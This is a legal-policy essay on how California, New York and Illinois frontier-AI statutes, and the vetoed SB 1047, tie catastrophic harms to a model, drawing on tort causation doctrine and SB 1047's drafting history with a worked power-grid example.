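# Attributing catastrophic harm to a single frontier model in US state AI statutes

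## The regulated model, and how courts decide that someone caused a harm

US state laws on the most powerful AI systems define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that its developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used to adapt the model later through fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to train one, and a "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. New York then enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois followed with its own frontier law.

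These are mainly laws about planning and disclosure. According to *California’s SB 53*, a guide from the Washington policy group Future of Privacy Forum, California requires large developers to publish a yearly framework on how they find and reduce catastrophic risks. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. All frontier developers must publish a report on a model before they deploy it. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

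Each of these duties depends on deciding which deaths and losses to attribute to a model. A model can injure people only through a person who follows its instructions or software that executes its output, and other factors usually contribute, such as a laboratory, a stolen password, or a hospital without a backup generator. A statute that counted every disaster in which a model played some part would cover an arsonist who asked a chatbot for directions to a warehouse, while one that required the model to be the only cause would cover almost nothing. Legislators have therefore written linking phrases into the definitions, "caused or materially enabled" in one bill and "materially contribute" in another. Judges who have to interpret these phrases are likely to start from familiar tort law, the civil law on injuries that one party does to another.

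### But-for cause and substantial factor

In a tort case, the plaintiff (the injured party who sues) must prove that the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact of the injury, which is a question of what happened. The plaintiff must also prove that the conduct was a legal cause, or proximate cause in older language, which is a question of how far responsibility should extend. Courts have to set a limit because every event has factual causes running back indefinitely. The plaintiff must show that each is more likely than not, so a fifty-fifty chance is not enough.

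Under the traditional but-for test, a defendant's conduct is a cause in fact of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without that conduct, with everything else unchanged. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and the company produced evidence that the force of the collision would have broken them in any car. The California Supreme Court held that General Motors was entitled to a jury instruction on that theory, since a defect that made no difference to the injury did not cause it. A developer whose model gave an attacker information that he could have found in a library would make the same argument.

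California no longer uses the but-for test as its general formula for causation. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a jury had found that the defendants were negligent but that their negligence was not a proximate cause of a 12-year-old's drowning. The California Supreme Court chose a jury instruction that used the words "substantial factor" over one built on the but-for test. Trial judges now work from the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), under which a factor is substantial if a reasonable person would say that it contributed to the harm. A remote or trivial factor does not qualify, but a substantial one need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test back by providing that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the two tests give the same answer in most cases.

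The leading decision on how small a contribution can be and still count is the California Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997). Charles Rutherford worked for 40 years at the Mare Island Naval Shipyard, for long periods aboard ships where other men were installing or removing asbestos insulation. He also smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for at least 30 years. He died of lung cancer in 1988, having sued nineteen makers and distributors of asbestos products. Nearly all of them except Owens-Illinois, which made Kaylo insulation from 1948 to 1958, settled before the jury divided the blame. The jury assigned 1.2 percent of the fault to Owens-Illinois, 2.5 percent to Rutherford, and 96.3 percent to everyone else.

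Nobody could say which fibers had started the tumor. Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that the risk rises with the total dose, though the company's expert thought that a very light exposure might be insignificant, or nearly so, beside very heavy ones. The biology was unsettled. If the cancer builds up from many small injuries, each significant exposure is a cause of it. If one fiber or group of fibers sets it off, the other exposures play no part, and nobody will ever know which exposure was responsible. The court did not require the family to prove either theory. It held that exposure to a company's product is a substantial factor in causing the cancer if, in reasonable medical probability, it was a substantial factor in adding to the *risk* of the cancer. The contribution only had to be "more than negligible or theoretical".

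Owens-Illinois had 1.2 percent of the fault but owed $177,047 in economic damages, about 64 percent of the total the jury had found, and $2,160 in noneconomic damages. In California, each party at fault can owe the entire economic loss, less an adjustment for what others have paid in settlement. Under Proposition 51, a ballot measure, it owes only its own share of the noneconomic loss. Whether a party is a cause is therefore a separate question from how much it pays, even within a single lawsuit.

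Applying *Rutherford* to other harms calls for caution for two reasons. First, its rule about risk is specific to asbestos-related cancer. The court justified the rule on the ground that fibers can't be traced, and the Judicial Council keeps a separate instruction for it. Second, the court warned against putting too much weight on the word "substantial". Judges adopted the substantial-factor test to help plaintiffs who would lose under the but-for test, but defendants whose conduct was clearly a but-for cause have since used it to argue that their part was too small to matter.

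In Illinois nearly the same words mean something narrower. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's *First Springfield Bank & Trust v. Galman* (1999), conduct is a cause in fact only if it is "a material element and a substantial factor" in bringing about the injury. The court defines this as conduct without which the injury would not have occurred, which is the but-for test. New York courts usually require that the defendant's negligence was a "substantial cause" of the events that produced the injury, and they were still applying that test in 2020. So a word such as "material" or "substantial" in a statute has no single meaning across states.

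### Causes that combine, and causes that are one too many

Most injuries have several causes, and the law allows for that. If one driver speeds, another runs a red light, and a passenger is hurt who would have been safe had either driven properly, each driver is a but-for cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm remains responsible for it even if someone or something else was a substantial factor too. Similarly, under the Illinois Courts' *Proximate Cause* (2021), a proximate cause need not be the only cause, nor the last or nearest one.

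A defendant may still argue that someone else was the sole cause. Denning and Nolan (2025), in *Sole Proximate Cause Discussion*, report that an Illinois appellate court ruled in a hospital case, *Johnson v. Advocate Health*, that a defendant is entitled to an explicit jury instruction on that theory. The committee responsible for the Illinois instructions had withdrawn the older wording in 2021 and merged it into the general instruction.

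The hard case is overdetermined harm, in which there were more causes than the harm needed. For example, two careless people each light a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the harm, because the house would have burned down without that person's fire. The owner therefore recovers nothing, even though two negligent people burned down the house.

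California drops the but-for test for such a case. The Judicial Council of California directs judges to leave out the optional last sentence when several forces operated independently at the same time and each was sufficient to cause the same harm. The jury then decides only the broader question of whether each was a substantial factor. The rule comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, and it allows the jury to find causation but does not require it to.

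The exception for causes "each sufficient by itself" would be narrow if courts read it literally. Suppose that three factories each release one unit of poison into a river, and that two units are enough to kill the fish. No factory's unit was sufficient, and none was necessary, since the other two would have killed the fish. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2017), a cigarette case, a California appellate court held that multiple sufficient causes also exist where there are more than two causes and *partial combinations* of them would have been enough to cause the harm. The trial judge had therefore been right to refuse the but-for instruction. This extension matters wherever many small contributors act at once, because under the but-for test none of them counts as a cause if the others would have been enough without it.

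Under the Illinois definition, a substantial factor is something without which the injury would not have occurred, so neither of the two fires would count as one. *Galman* did not involve redundant causes, and the court might not apply the definition to them. But a defendant in a case with redundant causes would certainly quote it.

### Another person's act in between

Even if the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact of the harm, a later act by someone else may end the defendant's responsibility. Such an act is called a superseding cause. This is the part of tort law that bears most directly on frontier developers, because most imaginable catastrophes involving an AI model include a person who chose to do harm.

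In California the defendant carries the burden. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant who blames a third party must prove four things:

1. The third party acted after the defendant did.
2. A reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.
3. The defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the third party would act wrongfully.
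4. The kind of harm that resulted was different from the kind that one could have expected from the defendant's own conduct.

A defendant must succeed on all of them. A crime by someone else does not automatically relieve the defendant of liability. In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), a California appellate court noted that "extraordinary" can describe an act that nobody could have predicted or an act that ordinary people do not commit. Only the first meaning helps the defendant. Under the second, almost every serious crime would be extraordinary, and no one would ever be liable for failing to guard against criminals, which is not the law.

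The New York Court of Appeals' *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp* (1980) applies this idea to what looks like a freak accident. In November 1973 Harold Derdiarian was helping to seal a gas main in a street trench in Mount Vernon, New York. Felix, the contractor, had protected the site with a single wooden barricade. James Dickens, who had epilepsy and had neglected to take his medication on time, had a seizure while driving. His car crashed through the barricade, threw Derdiarian into the air and hit a kettle of liquid enamel at 400 degrees. The enamel splattered over Derdiarian and set him on fire, but he survived. His traffic-safety expert testified that the usual practice was to block the full width of the excavation with a barrier, such as a truck or a pile of dirt, and to use two flagmen instead of one. The jury put 55 percent of the liability on Felix, 35 percent on Dickens and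 10 percent on Con Edison, the utility that owned the gas main.

Felix argued that Dickens alone had caused the accident. The court disagreed, reasoning that an intervening act does not break the causal connection if it is a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation that the defendant's negligence created. Barricades exist because drivers sometimes run into work sites, so the fact that a driver did so did not relieve Felix of liability. Felix did not have to foresee the epilepsy or the kettle, so long as the general risk and the character of the injuries were foreseeable.

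The court contrasted the case with its own decision in *Ventricelli v. Kinney System Rent A Car* (1978). A rental company had supplied a car with a defective trunk lid, and another driver hit the customer when he stopped to fix it. The negligence explained why he was standing there, but the court held that the company was not liable. Preventing collisions is not the reason to fix a trunk lid. The New York Court of Appeals followed the same reasoning in a 2006 case in which a third party had given a patient an ill-fitting replacement wheelchair. The third party's act operated upon the original negligence but did not flow from it.

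*Galman*, the Illinois case, reached the opposite result from *Derdiarian*. In 1989 Howard Dobson left a tanker truck in a no-parking zone on a four-lane street in Springfield. May Phillippart walked past the marked crosswalk and started across the street in front of the truck, which hid the traffic from her. A car hit her, and she died of her injuries. The jury found damages of $1 million and put 45 percent of the fault on her, which left an award of $550,000. The Illinois Supreme Court set aside the award against Dobson and his employer. It accepted that the truck was a cause in fact, because with a clear view she would presumably have timed her crossing better. But it held that someone who parks illegally at mid-block could not reasonably anticipate that a pedestrian would pass up an open crosswalk and cross unlawfully without a view of traffic. The court distinguished an earlier case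 in which a bus driver had stopped *on* a crosswalk and so forced a 12-year-old into the road.

Justice Harrison dissented sharply, arguing that Dobson had read the sign and had parked near ten schools just as classes were letting out, because he wanted to go home to shower and make some phone calls. Harrison added that the jury had already weighed Phillippart's carelessness in its 45 percent.

The courts in *Derdiarian* and *Galman* applied much the same test, and much of the difference between their results comes from how specifically each described the event that the defendant had to foresee. The New York judges described theirs broadly, as a car entering a badly protected work area and hurting a worker. The Illinois majority described theirs in detail, including the jaywalking. The Springfield accident sounds foreseeable if it is described as a badly parked truck hiding a pedestrian from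 traffic, and the Mount Vernon accident sounds like the freak event that Felix said it was if the description includes the missed pill and the enamel. The Illinois majority's view has some principled support, since the city allowed parking on that spot at other hours and the ban can hardly have been meant to protect people crossing mid-block. Even so, anyone who has to decide whether a catastrophe was a "foreseeable" result of releasing a model will face the same choice of description, and no formula settles it.

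Illinois courts have kept foreseeability as a separate requirement. In a wrongful-death case over a suicide, the state supreme court held that the plaintiff had to allege facts showing both that the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact of the death and that suicide was a foreseeable and likely result of that conduct (summarized in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Turcios v. The DeBruler Company*, 2015).

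### When nobody can prove whose product it was

In the cases so far, someone knew what the defendant did. In other cases, the plaintiff can show that one of several parties injured him but not which one. If courts apply the rules of causation strictly, he loses against all of them.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters negligently fired their shotguns toward the plaintiff at about the same time, and a single pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet was equally likely to have come from either gun, so he could show no more than an even chance that a given hunter had shot him. The California Supreme Court approved shifting the burden of proof to the hunters. Each had to show that the pellet was not his, and if neither could, the plaintiff could collect full damages from either. This rule is called alternative liability. In *Rutherford*, the court listed the facts that had made the shift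 fair: both possible culprits were before the court, both had been equally negligent, the injury was instantaneous and indivisible, only one of them had caused all of it, and without the shift both would have escaped liability.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) strained that rule. The plaintiff had been exposed before birth to DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and sued on behalf of a class for the resulting injuries. About 200 companies had made the drug from a common formula, and she could not discover which one had made her mother's pills. Only five were in court, so quite possibly none of them was responsible, and the California Supreme Court agreed that it would be unfair to make each of the five prove its innocence under the *Summers* rule. It devised market-share liability instead. If the plaintiff sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might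 have taken, each owed a part of the judgment equal to its share of that market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. A company with a fifth of the market would pay a fifth of each award. In any one case it would probably be paying for another company's pills, but over many cases its payments would roughly match the harm it had done.

The New York Court of Appeals went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), another DES case in which the plaintiffs could not identify the manufacturers. It held each company liable only for its share of the national market, so a plaintiff might recover less than her full loss. The court based liability on the risk that each company had created for the public at large. *Summers* and *Sindell* relax the rules of proof but let a defendant avoid liability by showing that it did not cause the injury. Under *Hymowitz*, a company that sold DES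 for use in pregnancy is liable even if it proves that it did not make the pills the plaintiff's mother took. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected market-share liability for DES in *Smith v. Eli Lilly* (1990).

Courts have not extended these rules far beyond their original facts. In *Rutherford*, the trial judge had told the jury that once the family proved exposure to Kaylo, Owens-Illinois had to prove that Kaylo was not a cause. The California Supreme Court called that instruction a harmless error. More than 165 companies had made or supplied asbestos products, most were not in court, and the products differed widely in how dangerous they were. Another California court had said that asbestos suppliers "did not fire the same shot". Market share is a sensible proxy for harm when products are interchangeable, as DES pills were. Frontier models fit that condition poorly because they differ in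 ability and safeguards.

### Assessing, reporting, paying

Courts developed this doctrine to decide, after an injury, whether a defendant must pay for it. The enacted frontier laws instead use causal language to define which risks a developer must assess and which events it must report. It is easy to confuse these uses with liability. The Future of Privacy Forum, comparing SB 53 with the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act, describes the New York wording as a narrower "liability standard", although that wording is part of a definition of the harms a developer must guard against.

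The duty to assess applies before anyone has been hurt, so there is no plaintiff and no burden of proof. The developer has to decide which possible disasters belong in its assessment, and the causal phrase determines which ones it can leave out. The choice between tests matters a great deal here. If several companies' models would give a terrorist equally good help, a strict but-for test would let each company leave him out, because he would manage without its model. If contribution is enough, every company has to consider him. *Rutherford* is the nearest precedent in spirit, because the court there asked what a product added to a risk. But it did so because no one could know the facts of a death that had already happened, not because it was assessing future harm.

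A reporting duty arises after the event and must be met quickly. Rutherford filed suit in January 1988, and the California Supreme Court did not rule on causation until August 1997. A frontier developer in California has 15 days to report, and must decide for itself whether its model caused the harm, without a medical consensus, an apportionment of fault or the other parties' evidence. An unnecessary report wastes a few hours of an official's time, while a missing one may leave the state unaware of a continuing danger. That is a reason to read a causal phrase more broadly when it triggers a report than when it determines damages.

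The enacted definitions do not address compensation for victims. Someone injured in a catastrophe that involved a frontier model would have to sue under ordinary tort law, with all the requirements above, and could lose even if the developer had rightly reported the event as a critical safety incident. The statutes might still help a plaintiff in such a suit. In *Derdiarian* the jury could treat the breach of a city safety ordinance as some evidence of negligence, and in Illinois a plaintiff can sue on a statutory violation if she belongs to the class that the statute protects, her injury is of the type it was meant to prevent, and the violation proximately caused the injury. That last condition would be difficult for a plaintiff who relies on a frontier law, because it is hard to see how a developer's failure to publish a framework could by itself cause a death.

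Courts do not always apply the tort meaning of causation when they interpret a statute. According to LexPlug's *People v. Nere Case Brief*, a summary for law students, the Illinois Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a drug-induced homicide case need only prove that the drug the defendant delivered was a "contributing cause" of the death. They do not have to show that the victim would have lived without it. The same court defines a substantial factor in but-for terms in tort cases, but it accepts a looser test under this criminal statute. An Illinois judge interpreting a frontier AI law could find support for either test.

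## SB 1047 in 2024: harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's first bill to regulate frontier models, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047), on February 7, 2024. Both houses passed it by the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In its final form, the bill would have regulated developers of a "covered model", which usually meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million.

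Legislators repeatedly rewrote the bill's definition of the harm a covered model might do. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between February and September, and the last defines the link between model and harm quite differently from the early ones.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Until June 2024 the bill's central term was "hazardous capability". CalMatters' compilation of the bill's texts, *SB 1047* (2024), shows the term in the official digest of the February version. The June 5 version, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), defines a hazardous capability as a covered model's capacity to enable one of several listed harms, where the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to such a model. That version defines "critical harm" only by reference to the same list.

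This wording required comparing the world with the model to the world without it, but it was looser than a but-for test. A harm counted even if the attacker could have caused it without the model, so long as doing so would have been much harder. In the June 5 text, the attacker was compared with someone who had no access to *any* covered model, except those whose developers had certified them as harmless. A developer therefore could not excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one.

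The comparison disappeared later that month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), proposed on June 18 to drop "hazardous capability" and to write the whole bill in terms of a model's "causing or enabling" a critical harm. One reason was tidiness, because the two terms pointed at each other. The other was that the comparison could excuse too much. The committee's example was an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered it, because whoever made the model could just as easily have picked up a knife. (The example is a little strained, since a stabbing spree would have to be enormous to reach the bill's thresholds, but the logic holds for larger harms.)

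Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had meant the comparison to leave out information that a model could supply but that anyone could easily find elsewhere, for instance online. So the committee replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". It acknowledged that this would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what other people post on them. It also acknowledged that the exclusion did not deal with information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it. Wiener promised to keep working on the language, and the Assembly amended the bill on June 20.

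The word "materially" was added later. By July 3, "materially enabling" appeared in a clause protecting employees who report dangerous models, and by August 19, "materially enabled" appeared in the definition of critical harm. The committee's June text had one exclusion, for public information, while the July text had two and the August text had three. The exclusion for models combined with other software therefore most likely dates from the July 3 amendments, which followed a vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

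The August changes answered pressure from industry. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, but did not attribute particular wording to any of them (Calvin, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quoted Wiener as believing that he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had proposed amendments, but that does not show that it proposed the causal language. The June change was the committee's own, but it is less clear who asked for "materially".

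### Four harms and two thresholds

The Legislature sent the governor a text in which "critical harm" meant any of four harms "caused or materially enabled by" a covered model or a derivative, which was the bill's term for a copy of one, altered or not. In the copy held by an online archive of AI laws, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the four are, in substance:

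1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties result.
2. A model conducts cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for conducting them, and they result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
3. An AI model acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it, and this results in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
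4. Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs that is comparably severe.

The $500 million figure would have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill did not define "mass casualties" or give a number, so a developer would have had to guess whether twenty deaths were enough. The weapons category had no dollar figure, so if a radiological device made a port unusable for a year and killed nobody, the loss could count only as a harm of comparable severity.

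Some of the bill's causal requirements are in the harm categories rather than in the phrase "materially enabled". The June 5 version covered cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage, regardless of the model's role. The final version required that a model conduct the attack or give *precise instructions* for it. A model that tidied up an attacker's code or explained how networks work would fall outside the cyberattack category, however useful its help was.

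The category for autonomous conduct is broader than it first appears. It applies to conduct by "an artificial intelligence model", which does not have to be a covered model, as long as a covered model caused or materially enabled the resulting harm. If someone used a covered model to build a small autonomous program that emptied a bank's accounts, the loss could still be a critical harm attributable to the covered model.

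### Three exclusions

The exclusion for public information had become more precise since June. It removed harm caused or materially enabled by information that a model outputs if that information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or a derivative. In Calvin's example of the "ordinary person" test, harm would count if a model did the expert work of combining obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon, even though every paper was in a library. The added words about sources met part of the committee's June objection, because another covered model's output no longer counted as a public source. But if someone had copied that output onto a website, a developer could still argue that the website was the source.

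The exclusion applied only to *information*. A model that runs commands on a computer or steers a machine, such as a robot that stabs someone, does more than supply information, so its developer could not have relied on the argument that anyone could have looked up how to do the same thing.

When a covered model was "combined with other software, including other models", the combination exclusion ruled out the resulting harm unless the covered model had materially contributed to "the other software's ability to cause or materially enable the harm". The exclusion clearly applies to an attack system whose dangerous part is another company's model, while the covered model only translates its messages into English. The covered model adds nothing important to the system's ability to do damage, so its developer is not responsible for the damage.

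In that case it makes no difference whether the test is the model's contribution to the harm or to the other software's ability to cause it, but in other cases it does. Suppose a covered model connected to a chemical plant's control software opens a valve and releases a toxic cloud over a town. The control software could open that valve before anyone connected the model. On a literal reading, the model contributed a great deal to the harm but nothing to the software's ability to cause it, so the definition excludes the harm. The same problem arises with any AI agent that does damage through ordinary tools, such as a web browser, a bank's payment system or a command line.

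A court would probably have resisted that result. It could have said that control software cannot cause a disaster by itself, and that it gained that ability when someone connected a model that would misuse it. It could also have pointed out that a model can hardly act except through other software, so the literal reading would leave little in the category for autonomous conduct. The final section of the bill's operative text also directed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. These are good arguments, but they depart from the clause's wording.

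A model can also contribute to other software's ability to cause harm without contributing to the harm that occurs. Criminals might use a covered model to add a feature to their malware that lets it disable hospital equipment, but then shut down the hospitals with a stolen password instead. The combination exclusion would not apply, because the model contributed to the malware's ability to cause that harm. The developer would have to argue under the general requirement that the model neither caused nor materially enabled the shutdown. A later California bill avoided this problem by excluding combined harm only where the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

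The remaining exclusion, added in August, focused on the developer rather than the model. It covered harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a covered model or derivative did not cause or materially enable. The exclusion might matter in two situations, even though a model that causes a disaster would not exist unless its developer had created it. In Calvin's example, a malicious person turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch, so the original was no help. The altered copy causes the harm, and the original developer contributes nothing to it. In the other situation, an attacker uses the developer's model but would have used an equivalent one if that model had never existed. Whether the exclusion covers this harm depends on what "materially enabled" means.

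Because the bill included "storage," a developer whose model was stolen could not have argued that the thief's acts were unrelated to its own if its careless storage had made the theft possible.

### What "materially enabled" would have required

The bill did not define "caused or materially enabled." A walkthrough circulated as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* suggested that courts would often look at whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. It made this prediction only when explaining the exclusion for harms that the developer's own acts did not bring about.

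Calvin's account is similar but not identical. He wrote that ordinary tort law would not treat the developer as having caused or materially enabled a harm if the attacker could have managed "just as easily" without its model and access "didn't help". Suppose a group could have made a biological weapon in two years without a model and made one in six months with it. The developer has a defense on the *Summary*'s test, because the group could have done the harm anyway, but not on Calvin's, because the model plainly helped. Two explanations sympathetic to the bill therefore give different answers when a model makes an already possible crime quicker or easier, which may be the most common kind of case.

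The but-for reading has some support. Calvin stated that the August amendment was not meant to override the background standard of tort law, and in tort law the but-for test and California's substantial-factor test usually give the same result. A judge interpreting the undefined phrase in light of such an explanation might well apply the familiar but-for test.

Reading "materially enabled" as requiring but-for causation raises three difficulties. First, the bill said "caused *or* materially enabled", and if enabling a harm meant being a but-for cause of it, "materially enabled" would add little to "caused". Second, in June the committee removed a comparison that excused a model only when the harm would not have been significantly more difficult without it, on the ground that this excused too much. The but-for reading would have put back a stricter comparison, which excuses even a model that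 made the harm much easier if the attacker would eventually have succeeded without it. Third, it would be odd for legislators to have done this by adding the word "materially".

The third difficulty arises when an attacker could have used any of several equally good models. Under a strict but-for test, the resulting disaster would not count as a critical harm for any of them. The June 5 wording, as explained above, had prevented this. The final bill dropped that wording, but its public-information exclusion still did not treat covered models as alternative sources of information. It is hard to see why the drafters would have barred a developer from arguing under one exclusion that the attacker could have got the information from a rival's chatbot, yet allowed the same argument under another. Although no court ever had to decide the question, the better reading is probably that "materially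 enabled" required more than trivial help, which but-for causation could show but was not required to show.

Opponents thought the bill reached too far however it was read. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose objections the committee quoted in June, complained that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". It argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, and not fall automatically on a developer who could not foresee or block every use. The Chamber was writing about the version before the June amendments, when the definition did not yet include "materially".

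Supporters had several replies. Calvin said that after August a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the malicious actor. The *Summary* added, correctly, that developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary tort law. In its analysis of the bill that spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee had cited the Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The bill also imposed a duty of care, so developers would not be automatically liable for harm.

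These replies answer the charge of automatic liability, but not the Chamber's main policy argument, that an intentional wrongdoer should bear the responsibility alone. California tort law does not accept that as a general rule, and neither did SB 1047. The final text had no separate clause on intervening people, and it voided any contract term shifting a developer's liability under the act to users in exchange for access to its products. Foreseeability would have mattered only in deciding what a reasonably careful developer would have guarded against.

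The committee criticized the exclusion for public information from the other side, questioning how much it would excuse. The words "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person", added in August, narrowed it. The *Summary* described the resulting bill as covering only "marginal risks", not weapon recipes that anyone could find with a search engine. This is fair for recipes but overstated for the bill as a whole, because the exclusion doesn't apply to what a model *does*, and a developer can argue about the marginal risk of an autonomous model only through the disputed phrase.

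### Duties, reports and penalties

The definition mattered at several points in a developer's work. Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. Its protections had to be adequate to meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling such a harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that critical harms could be traced back to the model. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause or materially enable a critical harm. The July text had "can" instead of "will", which made the ban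 on release much easier to trigger.

An August amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The bill listed the factors relevant to reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

One clause on testing omitted "materially", referring to an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. Someone could have argued from this that developers had to test for a wider class of harms than they had to prevent, but the wording looks more like a leftover from the June version.

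The reporting duty was looser still, because it applied even if nobody had been hurt. A developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General of any safety incident, such as a theft of the model's weights or a critical failure of its controls, that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm.

Civil penalties had a different causal test. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for a violation that "causes" death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that constitutes an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The clause uses neither "materially enabled" nor "critical harm". The Attorney General therefore had to connect the harm to the developer's violation, which is harder than connecting it to the model, but one injured person would have been enough.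 Before August, the bill had no such condition on penalties, and a developer could have owed one for a violation that hurt nobody.

SB 1047 also came closer to compensating victims than the laws California and New York later enacted. It would have let the Attorney General recover monetary and punitive damages, and the *Summary* described monetary damages as a way to redress harm caused by violations. An earlier draft provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text omits those words. Penalties would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund. The bill left in place other law under which victims could bring their own claims.

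### An attack on a power company, with numbers

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the computing power to train a covered model. A criminal group uses the model to get a precise plan for attacking the control systems of a California electricity company, and the resulting blackout does $620 million of damage. The plan includes a crucial step that an ordinary person could not have found elsewhere, so the public-information exclusion does not apply. The damage exceeds $500 million, the target is critical infrastructure, and the model gave precise instructions. Whether the blackout is a critical harm therefore depends on whether the model materially enabled it.

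Suppose that groups of this kind succeed in 40 percent of their attempts without such a model and in 60 percent with one, and that the model never causes an attack to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Out of ten attempts with the model, six succeed, and four of those six would have succeeded anyway. The probability that the model made the difference in any one successful attack is therefore one third. Under a but-for test, the Attorney General would have to show that it was more likely than not, and so would lose in all six cases, even though the model's availability led to two blackouts that would not otherwise have happened. In general, if the success rate is *p* without the model and *q* with it, the probability that the model made the difference is (*q* − *p*)/*q*, which exceeds one half only if *q* is more than double *p*. If the success rate without the model were 20 percent,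 the probability would be two thirds and the Attorney General would win.

The 40 percent case has a different result under Calvin's formulation, because a model that raises the chance of success by half has surely helped. The developer's duty before release does not depend on proof about any single attack. A developer that could foresee ten attempts could foresee two additional blackouts, and would need a very good reason to call that risk reasonable, even on the but-for reading.

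The text is also unclear on whether the $500 million threshold applies to the whole loss or only to the part that the model added. If a group did $620 million of damage with the model but could have done $450 million without it, the whole loss would exceed the threshold, but the $170 million that the model added would not. "Enabled" fits the whole loss better, since people usually speak of enabling an event rather than a percentage of it.

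To obtain a penalty, the Attorney General would still have to prove a violation and connect it to the blackout. If the developer skipped the cyberattack tests in its own protocol, and those tests would have revealed the problem in time to fix it, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation, about 3 percent of the damage, and $60 million for a later one. If the developer had run the tests with care and the group had got around reasonable safeguards, there would be no violation and no penalty, even though the blackout was a critical harm. If the developer had skipped the tests but the blackout had done only $80 million of damage, it would not have been a critical harm, but the maximum penalty for a first violation would still have been $20 million.

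## SB 1047 on copies that others modify or combine, and the veto

The blackout example assumed that the criminals used the model as its developer supplied it. They might instead have downloaded a copy, retrained it to stop refusing their requests, and connected it to hacking tools. SB 1047 would broadly have held the original developer responsible for such a copy, until someone else had trained it so much further that the bill treated the result as a new model.

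### Where responsibility changed hands

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to the governor, a derivative was any of the following:

1. An unmodified copy of a covered model.
2. A copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning.
3. A copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a computing cost of more than $10 million.
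4. A copy combined with other software.

Fine-tuning meant adjusting a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by exposing it to more data. "Post-training modification" covered any change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software.

Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million in computing. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have become a developer, with the same duties as the company that trained the original. No other kind of change would have had this effect. A firm that built a covered model into a chemical plant's control system, for example, would have had no developer's duties, however much it spent.

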